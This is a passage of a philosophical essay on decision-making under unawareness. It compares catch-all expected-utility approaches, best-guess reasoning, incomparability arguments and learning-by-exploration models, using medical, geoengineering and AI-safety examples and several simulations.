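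Suppose each treatment has a 5 per cent chance of a surprise. If the doctor values any surprise at −400, the new drug is worth 0.95 × 75 − 20 = 51.25 and the old treatment 0.95 × 60 − 20 = 37, so the new drug is the better choice. Now suppose she expects milder surprises from the old treatment, because decades of use would probably have exposed anything terrible, and values them at −20. The old treatment is then worth 56 and becomes the better choice. The probability of a surprise is the same for both treatments, so the ranking changes only because she expects the surprises to differ in kind.

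An observer who ignores such expectations can mistake reasonable preferences for inconsistent ones. In one of Vierø's examples, two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions and differ only in name. A woman prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second, because she associates the first with a good surprise and the second with a bad one. An observer who records both as "vaccine" would conclude that she prefers a vaccine to no vaccine and no vaccine to a vaccine. Vierø's test for such expectations compares two acts that have the same known consequences and lead to the unknown in the same single state. If a person strictly prefers one of them, she must have more than one kind of unknown in mind. The test can't show how many kinds, since a middling unknown is equivalent to some gamble between the best and the worst.

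If every act can have its own utility for the unknown, then with suitable numbers the formula can fit almost any ranking of acts that might surprise us. The woman's preference between two identical vaccines counts as rational in Vierø's model, although nothing in the example suggests that she has a good reason for it. The doctor does have a good reason, because there are decades of experience with the old treatment. This evidence distinguishes the two cases, but the formula leaves it to the agent to take evidence into account.

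### What past surprises are evidence for

Grant and Quiggin (2012; published in *Economic Theory* in 2013) show in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that, within the standard logic of belief and awareness, a person can't come to believe that she is missing something if she can't say what it is. In that logic, she believes whatever is true in every course of events she considers possible. She can describe these only in terms she already has, so she finds nothing in them that she is unaware of.

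Grant and Quiggin therefore turn to induction and define two kinds. Historical induction supports a proposition if it has been true in the past and never false. Everyone has repeatedly become aware of things they hadn't considered, so historical induction supports the proposition that this will keep happening. Induction over individuals supports a proposition's being true of everyone if it is true of some people and false of none. The doctor can see that her colleagues overlook possibilities, and she has no grounds for thinking she is an exception.

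In their system a proposition either has inductive support or lacks it, so to get a weight for the formula, the doctor also has to count past cases. If 4 of the last 40 drugs of this type had an effect nobody had listed, she might give a probability of 0.1 to the next one having such an effect, as in the table. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, in which a naturalist collecting specimens may find a species no one suspected existed. Karni and Vierø cite it as a forerunner of their own.

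DiGiovanni's record condition concerns consistent success, and without it the doctor loses one of her reasons for trusting an intuitive comparison. In the counting approach, by contrast, a bad record is just more evidence. If 12 of the 40 drugs had surprised people, she would raise the probability to 0.3 and find from the second table that she should switch if u*(x) is below 25. She may end up choosing the old treatment, but she can still compare the two. Grant and Quiggin don't rely on this calculation alone. They think people may reasonably rule out acts that are likely, by induction, to have unforeseen consequences.

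Counting drugs is easier than deciding which situations in general resemble each other. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn this from experience as well. Their awareness has tended to grow when they did something new or faced a more complex decision than they were used to, and they can learn to recognise such situations in advance. Biological pest control is an example. In the 1920s Australians released a moth that successfully controlled the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, but other species introduced there to control pests did much less well. A conservationist who knows this history has more reason to expect possibilities she can't name when someone proposes releasing another insect than when someone proposes digging the cactus up by hand.

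Their main case is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried geoengineering on the scale needed to counter climate change. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker who would favour it in every scenario she can describe. She then adds a catch-all column for scenarios she can't describe and decides against it, because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have been harmful disruptions in the past. They consider this sound expected utility reasoning. An observer can also infer from her decision that, for her, the catch-all counts against geoengineering heavily enough to outweigh everything else in her table.

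On this view, an agent who anticipates awareness growth may compare acts by at least a rough or imprecise expected utility, and she may turn down an act that looks good on every possibility she has thought of. She needn't be pessimistic about what she hasn't thought of. People go to film festivals partly in the hope of discovering kinds of film they have never heard of, and they can compare this with an evening at home.

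Steele and Stefánsson also propose a constraint called Awareness Reflection. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.4 to sunshine tomorrow, 0.4 to cloud, and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. If she expects that thinking of it would, on average, raise her probability for it above 0.2, she should be more confident of it now. Otherwise a bookmaker could offer her a series of bets, each of which she would consider fair, that would together guarantee her a loss. The constraint also applies to preferences. If the doctor predicts that she would prefer the old treatment once she was aware of more, and that nothing else about her would change, she has reason to prefer it already.

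This resembles DiGiovanni's requirement that one should expect one's idealized self to agree, but the standard is lower because the doctor defers to a version of herself who is aware of somewhat more, rather than one who could add up every consequence. Awareness Reflection still applies only if she can say which probabilities she might come to hold. Steele and Stefánsson point out that she can sometimes predict these without predicting what she will discover. If she has seen many drugs turn out to be less good than they first seemed after five years on the market, she can expect to become less confident in this one and can lower her confidence in advance.

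### Can anyone value the catch-all?

Both DiGiovanni and the philosopher Joe Roussos have pressed the objection that the catch-all has no determinate utility. To see its force, consider what its utility would have to be. "Some other effect" isn't a single outcome. It covers many, and its expected utility is an average of their values, weighted by how likely each would be if something unconceived happened:

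u*(x) = the sum, over unconceived outcomes, of P(outcome, given that something unconceived happens) × V(outcome)

The doctor can't write down a single term of this sum. She may have a feeling about the total, but it is a feeling about surprises in general, not an estimate of the harm this drug will do. The philosopher L. A. Paul is sceptical for a related reason. Steele and Stefánsson report that she thinks people judging an experience quite unlike any they have had can rely only on how much they value discovery itself.

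Karni and Vierø have a number for u*(x), but it comes from their first axiom, which rules out gaps in the ranking. An agent who finds acts incomparable in DiGiovanni's sense violates this axiom, because it includes a condition called negative transitivity: if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. In the earlier example, neither the coated tablet nor the plain one is better or worse than the old treatment. Negative transitivity then implies that the coated tablet is not better than the plain one, although in fact it is. Anyone who thinks that unawareness makes acts incomparable will therefore reject the axiom, and the theorem gives her no independent reason to accept it.

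Steele and Stefánsson reply that ordinary reasoning is full of propositions like the catch-all. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing the possibilities, such as a magpie attack in Australia. She can still give such an incident a probability and say how bad it would be. They conclude that a catch-all differs from other propositions only in being more abstract.

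I expect the cyclist, if pressed, would do better than the doctor, because she could name a dozen incidents and has seen some of them. The doctor can do something similar with the surprises that earlier drugs produced. If the four surprising drugs in her sample of forty left their patients at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the average is 50, and the new drug is worth 67.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 72.5. This method fills in the missing terms from experience, assuming that future surprises will resemble past ones. It is less convincing when the cases have less in common. Steele and Stefánsson's policymaker judges the unforeseen effects of major technologies to be bad on the whole, and the fact that early industry warmed the climate supports her judgment. But they also mention the first computer networks of the late 1960s, which led to pocket-sized computers that almost nobody had foreseen. Whether the average is negative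 depends on which technologies she counts and how she scores them.

A better reply, at least for the doctor, is that she doesn't need a determinate utility. Suppose she cares only about her patient, whose condition can't be worse than 0 or better than 100. With a 0.1 probability of a surprise, the new drug is then worth between 67.5 and 77.5. The whole range is above 60, so she should prescribe the drug even if she has no idea where in the range its true value lies. DiGiovanni could accept this verdict, because it holds on every assignment of value to the unknown. She does need limits on how probable a surprise is and how bad it could be. Her record with similar drugs helps her set the first, and her understanding of what a drug can do to one body helps her set the second.

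*Ambiguity and awareness*, by Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, builds such imprecision into a formal model. It represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, which generally gets smaller as her awareness grows. The model accounts for unawareness without requiring one exact weight. It also brings the weighing view much closer to DiGiovanni's. The remaining dispute is over how wide the set is for a given decision, and what the agent may do when the set doesn't settle the decision.

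As the scale grows, the limits become too wide to settle the comparison, as they did when the drug's hidden effect could also kill ten strangers. If an unknown effect could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the new drug's value at the same probability of 0.1 ranges from −32.5 to 167.5, so it is better than the old treatment at some values in that range but not at others. For the whole future, nobody has given a comparable limit on how good or bad an unconceived consequence could be.

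The scenarios outside the catch-all raise a further difficulty. Steele and Stefánsson can infer how the policymaker values the unknown because she has clear preferences about the scenarios she can describe fully. They concede that this method fails if every scenario on her list is too coarse, since she then has no fully described case to compare with the rest. DiGiovanni thinks we are in this position with hypotheses such as "AI takes over". Giving the catch-all a weight would not make these hypotheses any less vague.

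## The view that a best guess is enough

Many people accept that their list of possibilities is incomplete but deny that unawareness puts any special condition on acting. They think an agent should consider the possibilities she can see, guess which act is better, and follow the guess. If she understands the mechanisms poorly or has a bad record, her guess is less reliable, but she still has one. She may know little about what "AI takes over" would involve and still judge that, on balance, it is worth preventing.

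### Unawareness as ordinary uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today may be their effect on the far future. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages with the same concern, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We have presumably overlooked things too. But they think expected value reasoning can cope with this, for three reasons:

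1. Our models are coarse, and a finer distinction might change our estimates. But so might learning which state of the world is the actual one, and nobody has to know that before acting.
2. A catch-all can stand for the states we have left out.
3. The best act may be one that nobody has thought of, but this doesn't affect comparisons between the acts we have thought of.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness can change which probabilities are reasonable. They claim that their own figures are reasonable even so. One of these is that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or ruins its future. On their main estimate of how many people will ever live, that is worth a trillion lives per $100. They also work out how pessimistic someone would have to be to prefer buying bednets against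 malaria. If she expected only 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 per cent, and thought $1 billion would reduce that risk by only 0.001 per cent of its size, the spending would save

10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives

or 0.001 lives per $100, which is less than bednets achieve. They consider this combination unreasonable, though they admit that the issue is contentious.

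Even this pessimist thinks that AI safety work does a little good. All three of her numbers are positive, so their product can't be negative. DiGiovanni is more worried that the work could backfire, for example by making AI companies complacent. If it could also cause a catastrophe, the calculation becomes

lives saved = (chance of preventing a catastrophe − chance of causing one) × number of future lives

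A larger future raises the stakes, but whether the work can be expected to do good or harm depends only on which is more likely. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no more likely than the opposite.

DiGiovanni also rejects the comparison with ordinary uncertainty. Suppose one act saves two more lives than another in one scenario, and the other saves one more life in a scenario three times as likely. The second act is better on average, by 0.75 lives to 0.5. We can work this out because we know what is at stake in each scenario. We don't know what is at stake in "AI takes over", so we have to supply the values before we can trade them off.

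Greaves and MacAskill are right that a preference can be justified even if some future discovery would overturn it. The doctor's preference for the new drug may be an example. But their three reasons concern what an agent may do with estimates she already has, and they don't show that the estimates are any good. To support the estimates, they rely on their judgement that AI safety work is more likely to help than to harm, which DiGiovanni disputes.

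### Whether unknown effects cancel out

If the doctor has no idea whether the drug's unknown effects are good or bad, she might count them as zero. Greaves and MacAskill reason this way about trivial choices. Going shopping on a particular day can affect who is born centuries later, with enormous consequences. But we have no more reason to expect good consequences from going than from staying at home, so the unforeseen effects plausibly cancel out in expectation, and we can decide by the effects we foresee. They don't apply this reasoning to AI safety, because there the far-reaching effect is intended. Other defenders of best guesses do apply it to the unknown effects of such projects.

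DiGiovanni replies with the example of a campaign for the welfare of AI systems that may have experiences. Suppose a campaigner counts its unknown effects as zero on balance, then realises that public sympathy for AIs could help hostile ones take power. She has to add this cost, but she has also learned something about what else she may be missing. There may be many more costs of the same kind. Or she may have noticed this one because she is cautious by temperament, in which case the undiscovered effects could be mostly good. What occurs to her also depends on her interests and whom she happens to talk to. It would be a remarkable coincidence if, given all this, the remaining unknown effects still balanced out to exactly zero.

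One forum reader replied that this is good news, because if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear. This uncertainty doesn't mean that we have no information or that the right correction is zero.

His example doesn't show that zero was the wrong figure before the discovery. If a coin may be biased, we can reasonably put the probability of heads at 50 per cent, even though we know the first toss will shift our estimate up or down. DiGiovanni's reply is stronger given that people have already made many discoveries about far-reaching projects, which are like tosses we have already seen. Anyone who still counts the unknown effects as zero has to explain why those discoveries balance out.

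A critic in the forum's competition describes a case where cancelling seems more natural. Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks which is heavier. She is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which might favour the left. The critic expects no difference in weight on average. When Alice shows him a pebble from the left pile, he considers it weak evidence that the left pile is heavier, since an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the larger pile.

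Another reader objected that the pebble is much better evidence than anything the critic had before, so it doesn't test whether his earlier reasons cancelled out. A better test would be a breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If the critic would then bet on the pile that gained the dust, he must have treated his earlier reasons as exactly balanced.

Many people would make that bet, and it seems reasonable, because we know almost nothing that distinguishes the piles, or two shopping trips. But we know a good deal about how running a campaign differs from not running one, and much of it matters. Cancelling is most plausible when we could swap the two acts without changing anything important that we know about them, which is rarely true of far-reaching projects.

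### Intuitions slightly better than chance

Perhaps an agent doesn't need the unknown effects to cancel out, as long as her intuition picks the better act slightly more often than a coin would. Suppose it is right with probability p, and the better act is always better by the same amount, D. If she follows her intuition instead of doing the opposite, she gains on average

p × D − (1 − p) × D = (2p − 1) × D

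If p is 0.51, she gains 0.02 × D. That gain is small but positive, and D could be enormous when the whole future is at stake. Defenders of this argument point to forecasters, who do better than chance on hard political questions without modelling every possible cause.

DiGiovanni replies that the intuition is one more piece of evidence to weigh, and that we don't know how much weight it deserves. People's judgements may partly reflect the truth, but they also depend on which considerations happened to occur to them. If we can't narrow p down further than 0.45 to 0.55, the average gain could be anything from −0.1 × D to 0.1 × D. A further intuition that p is above 0.5 would need weighing in the same way. Even an intuition that favours one act may be only a mild sweetening, an improvement too small to make that act better than one it was incomparable with.

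The calculation also assumes that a mistake does no more harm than a correct choice does good. Suppose the agent is right 51 per cent of the time, but each correct choice gains D and each mistake loses 1.1 × D. Following her intuition then leaves her worse off on average, since 0.51 − 0.49 × 1.1 is about −0.03. So intuitions that are right more often than not could still do harm on balance if they tend to fail when the stakes are highest.

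One competition entry compares such intuitions with those of mathematicians, who can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. Their judgements aren't arbitrary, even though nobody can fully explain them. But mathematicians eventually see many conjectures proved or refuted, so they can find out whose hunches to trust, whereas nobody gets this kind of feedback on hunches about the whole future.

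The defender can reasonably ask why p would ever be below 0.5. If her intuition contains some truth and a lot of irrelevant influence, the irrelevant part should help as often as it hurts, which leaves her slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni argues that we have no reason to assume the irrelevant influences cancel out, though he doesn't think anything is deliberately pushing our intuitions away from the truth. So the argument from better-than-chance intuitions depends on the argument about cancelling and has the same problem.

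### Nothing to lose

Some forum readers concluded that people might as well keep following their best guesses. They reasoned that if DiGiovanni is wrong, a best guess is the way to find the better act. If he is right, no act is better than any other from an impartial point of view, so following the guess is no worse than doing anything else.

An entry in the 2026 competition develops this into a positive case for ignoring unawareness. Its author imagines a gambler with no memories and a box of 100 balls, each red or blue. She has seen 99 of them, all red, and has to bet on the last. If she began by treating every possible colouring as equally likely, the last ball is still as likely to be blue as red. If she began by favouring simple rules such as "all the balls are red", it is more than 99 per cent likely to be red. She cannot find out from any evidence which starting point is correct. But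 only the second lets her learn anything from the balls, so the author thinks she may act as if it were correct, whatever she believes.

The author then suggests a similar starting point for the impartial good: assume that the difference in value between two randomly chosen acts is usually small, about as large as a difference within one person's life. It then takes strong evidence to convince us that an act has a huge effect. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, the estimate we should end up with is

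estimate = suggested effect × (starting spread)² ÷ ((starting spread)² + (typical error)²)

Suppose the starting spread is one life. A malaria trial suggests that a donation will save 5 lives, with a typical error of 0.5, so the estimate is 4. A speculative argument suggests that the donation will also save a million lives in the far future, but with a typical error of 10 million. Its contribution comes to about 0.00000001 lives, and the donor can ignore it. (These figures are invented.)

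If the starting spread were a million lives, the same speculative argument would contribute about 9,900 lives, far more than the malaria trial. So the conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption. The author recommends a small spread mainly because it makes decisions possible, but other assumptions would do that too, and some would favour quite different acts. A small spread also seems hard to defend when the goal is the impartial good, although the author allows for large effects where the evidence is good, as when a single vote might decide an election.

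DiGiovanni's reply to the general argument is that we do have something to lose, because the impartial good isn't the only reason for acting. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in AI safety and staying at home to care for her father. If the impartial good favours neither, compassion or a promise may give her a reason to stay. She could still bet that DiGiovanni is wrong, but she would then have to weigh the impartial good against her duties to her father, and there is no agreed way to do that. He adds, without much confidence, that people often care about the impartial good because they dislike arbitrary distinctions, so it would be odd for them to give overwhelming weight to a method that relies on arbitrary numbers.

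If no other reasons are at stake, the argument shows that she may follow her best guess. DiGiovanni agrees, since he allows people to choose any act that isn't worse than the alternatives. But being permitted to choose an act doesn't justify believing that it is better. He thinks the distinction matters in practice, because someone who admits that she is working on AI risk for lack of a better idea will be more open to one when it comes along.

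### Exploiting incomplete preferences

A different kind of argument tries to show that an agent who finds acts incomparable will harm herself. In the doctor's case, the coated tablet was better than the plain one on either weighting, and both were incomparable with the old treatment. Suppose she has the coated tablets and a supplier offers her three trades in turn:

1. She may swap the coated tablets for the old treatment. Neither is better, so she agrees.
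2. She may swap the old treatment for the plain tablets. Again neither is better, so she agrees.
3. She may swap the plain tablets for the coated ones, for a fee worth 1 point. The coating is worth 2 points, so she agrees.

She now has the coated tablets she started with, but she has paid the fee, so she is 1 point worse off on either weighting. The supplier can then repeat the process. Philosophers call this a money pump, and some conclude that a rational agent must be able to compare any two options.

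DiGiovanni replies that the doctor doesn't have to make these trades. When the supplier offers her the plain tablets, she can refuse because she remembers that she recently had the coated ones. Refusing doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she didn't prefer the plain tablets to the old treatment. The money pump works only if she must ignore her past choices and consider nothing but the options still open to her. DiGiovanni finds this requirement much less plausible than his own premise that a preference based on total consequences needs an expectation about those consequences.

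A drawback of this reply is that two doctors with the same stock and the same offer may have to choose differently because one of them used to have the coated tablets. Some people will find this irrational, but it seems a minor problem compared with inventing a preference. Even a successful money pump would not settle which treatment the doctor should prefer, because she could protect herself just as well by ranking the old treatment above both tablets as by ranking it below them.

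### An impossibility result

Another 2026 competition entry, *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, challenges the use of sets of probability distributions more directly. Its author argues that no method of choosing with such sets can satisfy three plausible principles:

- **Consequentialism.** The agent's choice depends only on her set of distributions, which give the probability of each outcome for each act. She may choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin.
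- **Permutation.** If two acts swap consequences, the agent swaps the probabilities with which she chooses them.
- **Reflective stability.** If the agent can either decide in her usual way or have the decision made in some other way, she chooses her usual way, unless another choice would have exactly the same consequences.

The proof needs only two acts. Suppose a patient can take a white pill or a blue pill, and the doctor has two distributions. On the first, the white pill is certain to cure him and the blue pill is certain not to. On the second, it is the other way round. If the pills swap consequences, each distribution turns into the other, so the set stays the same. Consequentialism then requires the doctor to choose the white pill with the same probability as before, while permutation requires her to choose it with the probability she previously gave the blue pill. She can satisfy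 both only if she chooses each pill with probability one half.

Now suppose the doctor can hand the decision over to a colleague. In the first case, the colleague chooses the white pill with probability 0.75. In the second case, the colleague always chooses the blue pill, but a coin toss first determines whether anyone's choice will matter. If it lands tails, the patient recovers on the first distribution and not on the second, whichever pill he takes. The patient's chances of recovery are then as follows:

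| | On the first distribution | On the second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the doctor decides | 50% | 50% |
| Case 1: the colleague decides | 75% | 25% |
| Case 2: the doctor decides | 75% | 25% |
| Case 2: the colleague decides | 50% | 50% |

Reflective stability requires the doctor to keep the decision in both cases. She must therefore choose 50/50 over 75/25 in the first case and 75/25 over 50/50 in the second. But the two cases offer her the same pair of prospects, and consequentialism therefore requires the same choice in both, so no agent can satisfy all three principles.

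An agent with a single distribution avoids the contradiction. If she gives each of the doctor's two distributions a weight of one half, every option in the table has a 50 per cent chance of success, and reflective stability no longer requires her to keep the decision. The author doesn't take this as support for precise best guesses, and suggests several ways to avoid the contradiction, including a revised version of reflective stability. Another is that it may make no sense to be unaware of a simple yes-or-no fact in this way.

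One commenter objected to permutation, asking how killing a future dictator and sparing him could swap consequences. The author replied that the principle only compares two separate decisions, like choosing between two buttons before and after someone swaps their wires. This seems right, and permutation is hard to reject for an agent who cares only about consequences.

A defender of DiGiovanni's view would do better to reject reflective stability. His rule for comparing acts makes 50/50 and 75/25 incomparable, since each is better on one distribution. The doctor therefore has no reason to insist on making the decision herself. A weaker principle would require only that she never judge another way of deciding to be better than her own. She satisfies that principle in both cases, so there is no longer a contradiction.

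## The view that one acts in order to learn

An agent who won't act without a record of success may wait forever, because she can build a record only by acting. The doctor could let other doctors try the new drug first, but if they all reason as she does, nobody will ever prescribe it. This problem arises only for an agent who insists on a record and does nothing until she has one. DiGiovanni's two conditions require neither, because he doesn't treat a record as strictly necessary and he lets her choose either of two incomparable acts.

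Some people think that acting under unawareness can be justified as exploration, as medical trials are. Researchers give a new drug to a few volunteers, watch what happens and stop if it goes badly. They needn't believe that the drug is better than the old treatment, since the result will help them treat later patients either way. On this view, an agent should compare policies, meaning plans for what to do as she learns more. "Try the drug on a few patients, then keep whichever treatment does better" may be a good policy even if the drug and the old treatment are incomparable today.

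*Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, by Hayes, Young and colleagues, describes how people who don't explore can get caught in a learning trap. A false belief leads them to neglect options that would have rewarded them, and if they get feedback only on the options they choose, they may never find out that the belief was false. Rich and Gureckis reported this effect in 2018. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The limits of learning*, lists three later checks of their work, two successful and one mixed.

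*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments on whether trapped learners escape by watching someone else. A significant number did, but most stayed trapped even after a partner had shown them the best rule for choosing.

### Searching for undiscovered options

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and these determine the probabilities of her next state and her reward. Usually she knows every action open to her. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) drop this assumption. Their agent starts out aware of only some actions, and she has an extra move, "explore", which may reveal another. They have in mind cases like a humanoid robot with more than 20 independently moving joints. Its designers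 can program a few ways of walking by hand, but they can't think of every useful sequence of movements.

D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. It may rise, fall or stay the same as t increases. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves less surface to check. It falls for a mathematician looking for a proof, because each failure makes her more doubtful that one exists. It stays the same for an agent who tests possibilities at random from a fixed stock.

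Halpern and colleagues prove that, apart from some technical conditions, everything depends on one sum:

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to act near-optimally. In other words, she can bring her long-run average reward as close as she likes to that of someone who knew all the actions from the start, with as high a probability as she likes. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method of learning can guarantee this. (The sum uses j = 1 because they assume that a new action is never easier to find when fewer remain, which makes a single missing action the hardest case.)

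The reason is fairly simple. The probability that t attempts all fail is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

The probability that the agent still hasn't found the missing action is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first t chances. This probability shrinks to zero if S grows without limit, but levels off above zero if S levels off. The following table gives its values.

| Attempts | Chance is always 0.05 | Chance is 1/(t + 1) | Chance is 1/(t + 1)² |
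|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

Learning succeeds in the first two cases. In the first, the chance is constant, which fits an application that Halpern and colleagues discuss, learning to fly a helicopter by testing control inputs at random from a finite set. In the second, the chance falls after every failure, but slowly enough that the agent eventually succeeds.

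The last column is their example of failure. She knows that exactly one action is missing and what it is worth, but however long she searches, she has less than a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If her known action pays 60 and the missing one pays 100, she can't expect an average above 80. Halpern and colleagues compare her to someone looking for a proof of a famous conjecture, who knows how valuable success would be but not what the proof looks like.

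Under their algorithm, the agent stops exploring in a state once the chances of discovery add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the risk of overall failure she will tolerate. With one state, a δ of 0.04 and a constant chance of 0.05, that takes 93 attempts. The algorithm can run without the number of actions or states, because it starts with low guesses and raises them. But if the sum of chances grows extremely slowly, the search can take exponentially long. Halpern and colleagues advise robot designers in that position to have engineers devise the actions instead.

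So an agent can begin without a record and still do almost as well as possible in the end. But she must know D from the start, which means knowing how likely she is to discover something she hasn't thought of and how that likelihood changes as she fails. Halpern and colleagues say that their favourable result holds wherever the search space is "finite and understood", which comes close to DiGiovanni's understanding condition. A doctor testing doses of a familiar drug may know enough about the space, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate D for undiscovered ways of improving the whole future.

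The assumption about how hard actions are to find matters too. Halpern and colleagues describe a case where each discovery is less likely the more undiscovered actions there are, and the agent has no idea how many there are. However many attempts have failed, the best action could still be worth ten times anything she has found, and her failure so far could have had a probability of at least 90 per cent. If she knew an upper limit on the number of actions, she could work out how long to search.

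Exploring is also safe in their model. It never changes the state, so a failed attempt only uses up one step, and a few bad steps hardly affect a long-run average. This suits a chess player who explores by thinking, but it suits the doctor less well because she usually has to learn what a treatment does by giving it to someone.

### The agent who never acts

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, July 2026), a simulation essay written for the forum's competition, deals with the doctor's kind of problem, where the options are known but about half of them do harm. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses one of ten interventions or a safe option worth 0. The true value of each intervention is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An agent who tries an intervention sees its true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The essay compares four agents over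 300 runs.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Draws a possible value for each intervention from its current beliefs, and takes the highest if it is above 0 | about 661 |
| Free-picker | Has a range of expected values for each option, and picks at random among options that no other option clearly beats | about 670 |
| Random chooser | Picks any intervention at random | near 0 |
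| Defaulter | Has the same ranges as the free-picker, but tries an intervention only if its whole range is above 0 | exactly 0 |

An agent who knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770. The difference between the first two agents is within random variation. The defaulter never acted in any of the 300 runs. A harsher version, with worse interventions on average and noisier feedback, produced the same pattern.

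The defaulter's zero follows from its rule. Its initial range for every intervention runs from −1.5 to 1.5, so it stays with the safe option, sees no results and never revises the range. Only a few trials would have freed it. After n trials of an intervention with an average result of m, the range runs from

(n × m − 6) ÷ (n + 4) to (n × m + 6) ÷ (n + 4)

If someone had made the defaulter try one intervention eight times, with an average result of 1, its range would have become 0.17 to 1.17, and it would have carried on by itself. The free-picker gets these trials by chance. It begins with eleven options it can't rank, has fewer than two left on average by step 100, and ends with one. The defaulter stays trapped because it treats "not clearly better" as a reason to do nothing, whereas the people in the psychologists' experiments had a false belief to correct.

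According to the authorship note, Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the entire essay, including the argument, the simulations and the code. The human entrant chose this line of critique from several that the model proposed, directed the work, read the code and reproduced the results. The public code is about 300 lines of Python with fixed random seeds. The free-picker drops an option only if another option's range lies entirely above its own. DiGiovanni's rule would reject more options if the same unknowns affected several of them, as with the coated and plain tablets.

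From these results, dan.pandori argues that DiGiovanni faces a dilemma. If he lets people pick freely among incomparable projects, his argument makes little practical difference, since they end up behaving like people who maximise expected value. If he favours inaction, he contradicts himself, because inaction is incomparable with the projects too. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, and that other reasons, such as compassion or honesty, can settle the choice. His reply seems right, and it means that the simulation counts against a cautious habit rather than against his conclusion. In response, dan.pandori conceded that the argument doesn't strongly favour inaction, but still thinks that the evidence we gain from acting gives us a reason to act.

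The feedback in the simulation is also much better than most people get. Every trial gives immediate evidence about the whole value of the intervention, and the errors average to zero. A harmful trial loses a point or two and doesn't change the other options. The agents know all ten interventions and the general form of the noise, so strictly speaking they face uncertainty rather than unawareness.

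### Exploring compared with staying at home

Another model in the same essay comes closer to unawareness. A familiar field yields 1 point per step. An unfamiliar field works by a mechanism that the agent hasn't conceived of, and entering it once reveals the mechanism. With probability p the unfamiliar field is favourable and yields 2 points per step from then on. Otherwise the agent loses 50 points once and goes back to the familiar field. "Explore" means entering once and then staying or going back, and "abstain" means never entering.

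Over T steps, exploring gains about 1 × T points if the field is favourable and loses about 50 if it isn't. Leaving aside the time spent on entry, exploring is better on average if

p × T > (1 − p) × 50

so the threshold for p is roughly 50 ÷ (50 + T). The thresholds below are the essay's own, and the last column uses the approximation.

| Steps available (T) | Exploring is better if p is above | Average gain from exploring if p = 0.15 |
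|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | −41 |
| 50 | 0.51 | −35 |
| 100 | 0.34 | −27.5 |
| 250 | 0.17 | −5 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 32.5 |

Suppose the agent can say only that p is somewhere between 0.15 and 0.9. Over 500 steps, exploring is better at every value in that range, so she can prefer it without settling on one, even if she thinks the first contact will probably do harm. An agent can therefore justifiably prefer one policy to another even when she can't say what a single act will achieve. DiGiovanni grants, for the sake of argument, that exploring is better over some number of steps.

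But he points out that nobody knows T. If the agent may have anywhere from 100 to 500 steps left, and p may be as low as 0.15, exploring could lose 27.5 points or gain 32.5, and the two policies are again incomparable. Doubling the possible loss to 100 has a similar effect, since with p at 0.15 exploring then loses 10 points on average even over 500 steps. The essay's reply is that a long enough horizon will outweigh any bounded loss, and here about 570 steps would be enough.

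That answer works only if the loss happens once. Suppose a bad first contact also ruins the familiar field, so that the agent earns nothing afterwards. Both the possible gain and the possible loss then grow by 1 point with every step, and exploring is better only if p is above 0.5, no matter how many steps remain. An agent can benefit from what she learns from a failure only if she survives it. Patients who die in a trial can't go back to the old treatment, although the researchers can stop giving the drug to others.

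DiGiovanni also objects that the model makes learning too complete, since one visit tells the agent everything she needs to know about the field. In real life, people who work on a problem usually become aware of some new considerations, but becoming aware of all those that determine whether an act does more good than harm is much harder. The essay replies that DiGiovanni's own evidence consists of considerations people discovered by working on these problems, so he can't assume that further work will teach us nothing. But he doesn't need that assumption, because if each discovery can reverse the last verdict, people may learn a great deal and still be unable to say which act is better.

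### Effects nobody can observe

Feedback on near-term effects doesn't narrow the range for effects nobody will live to see. Suppose an intervention's near-term effect is worth between −1.5 and 1.5, as in the simulation, and its far-future effect between −40 and 45. Twenty trials would shrink the near-term range to a width of half a point, but the far-future range would still be 85 points wide, so nobody could compare the intervention with doing nothing.

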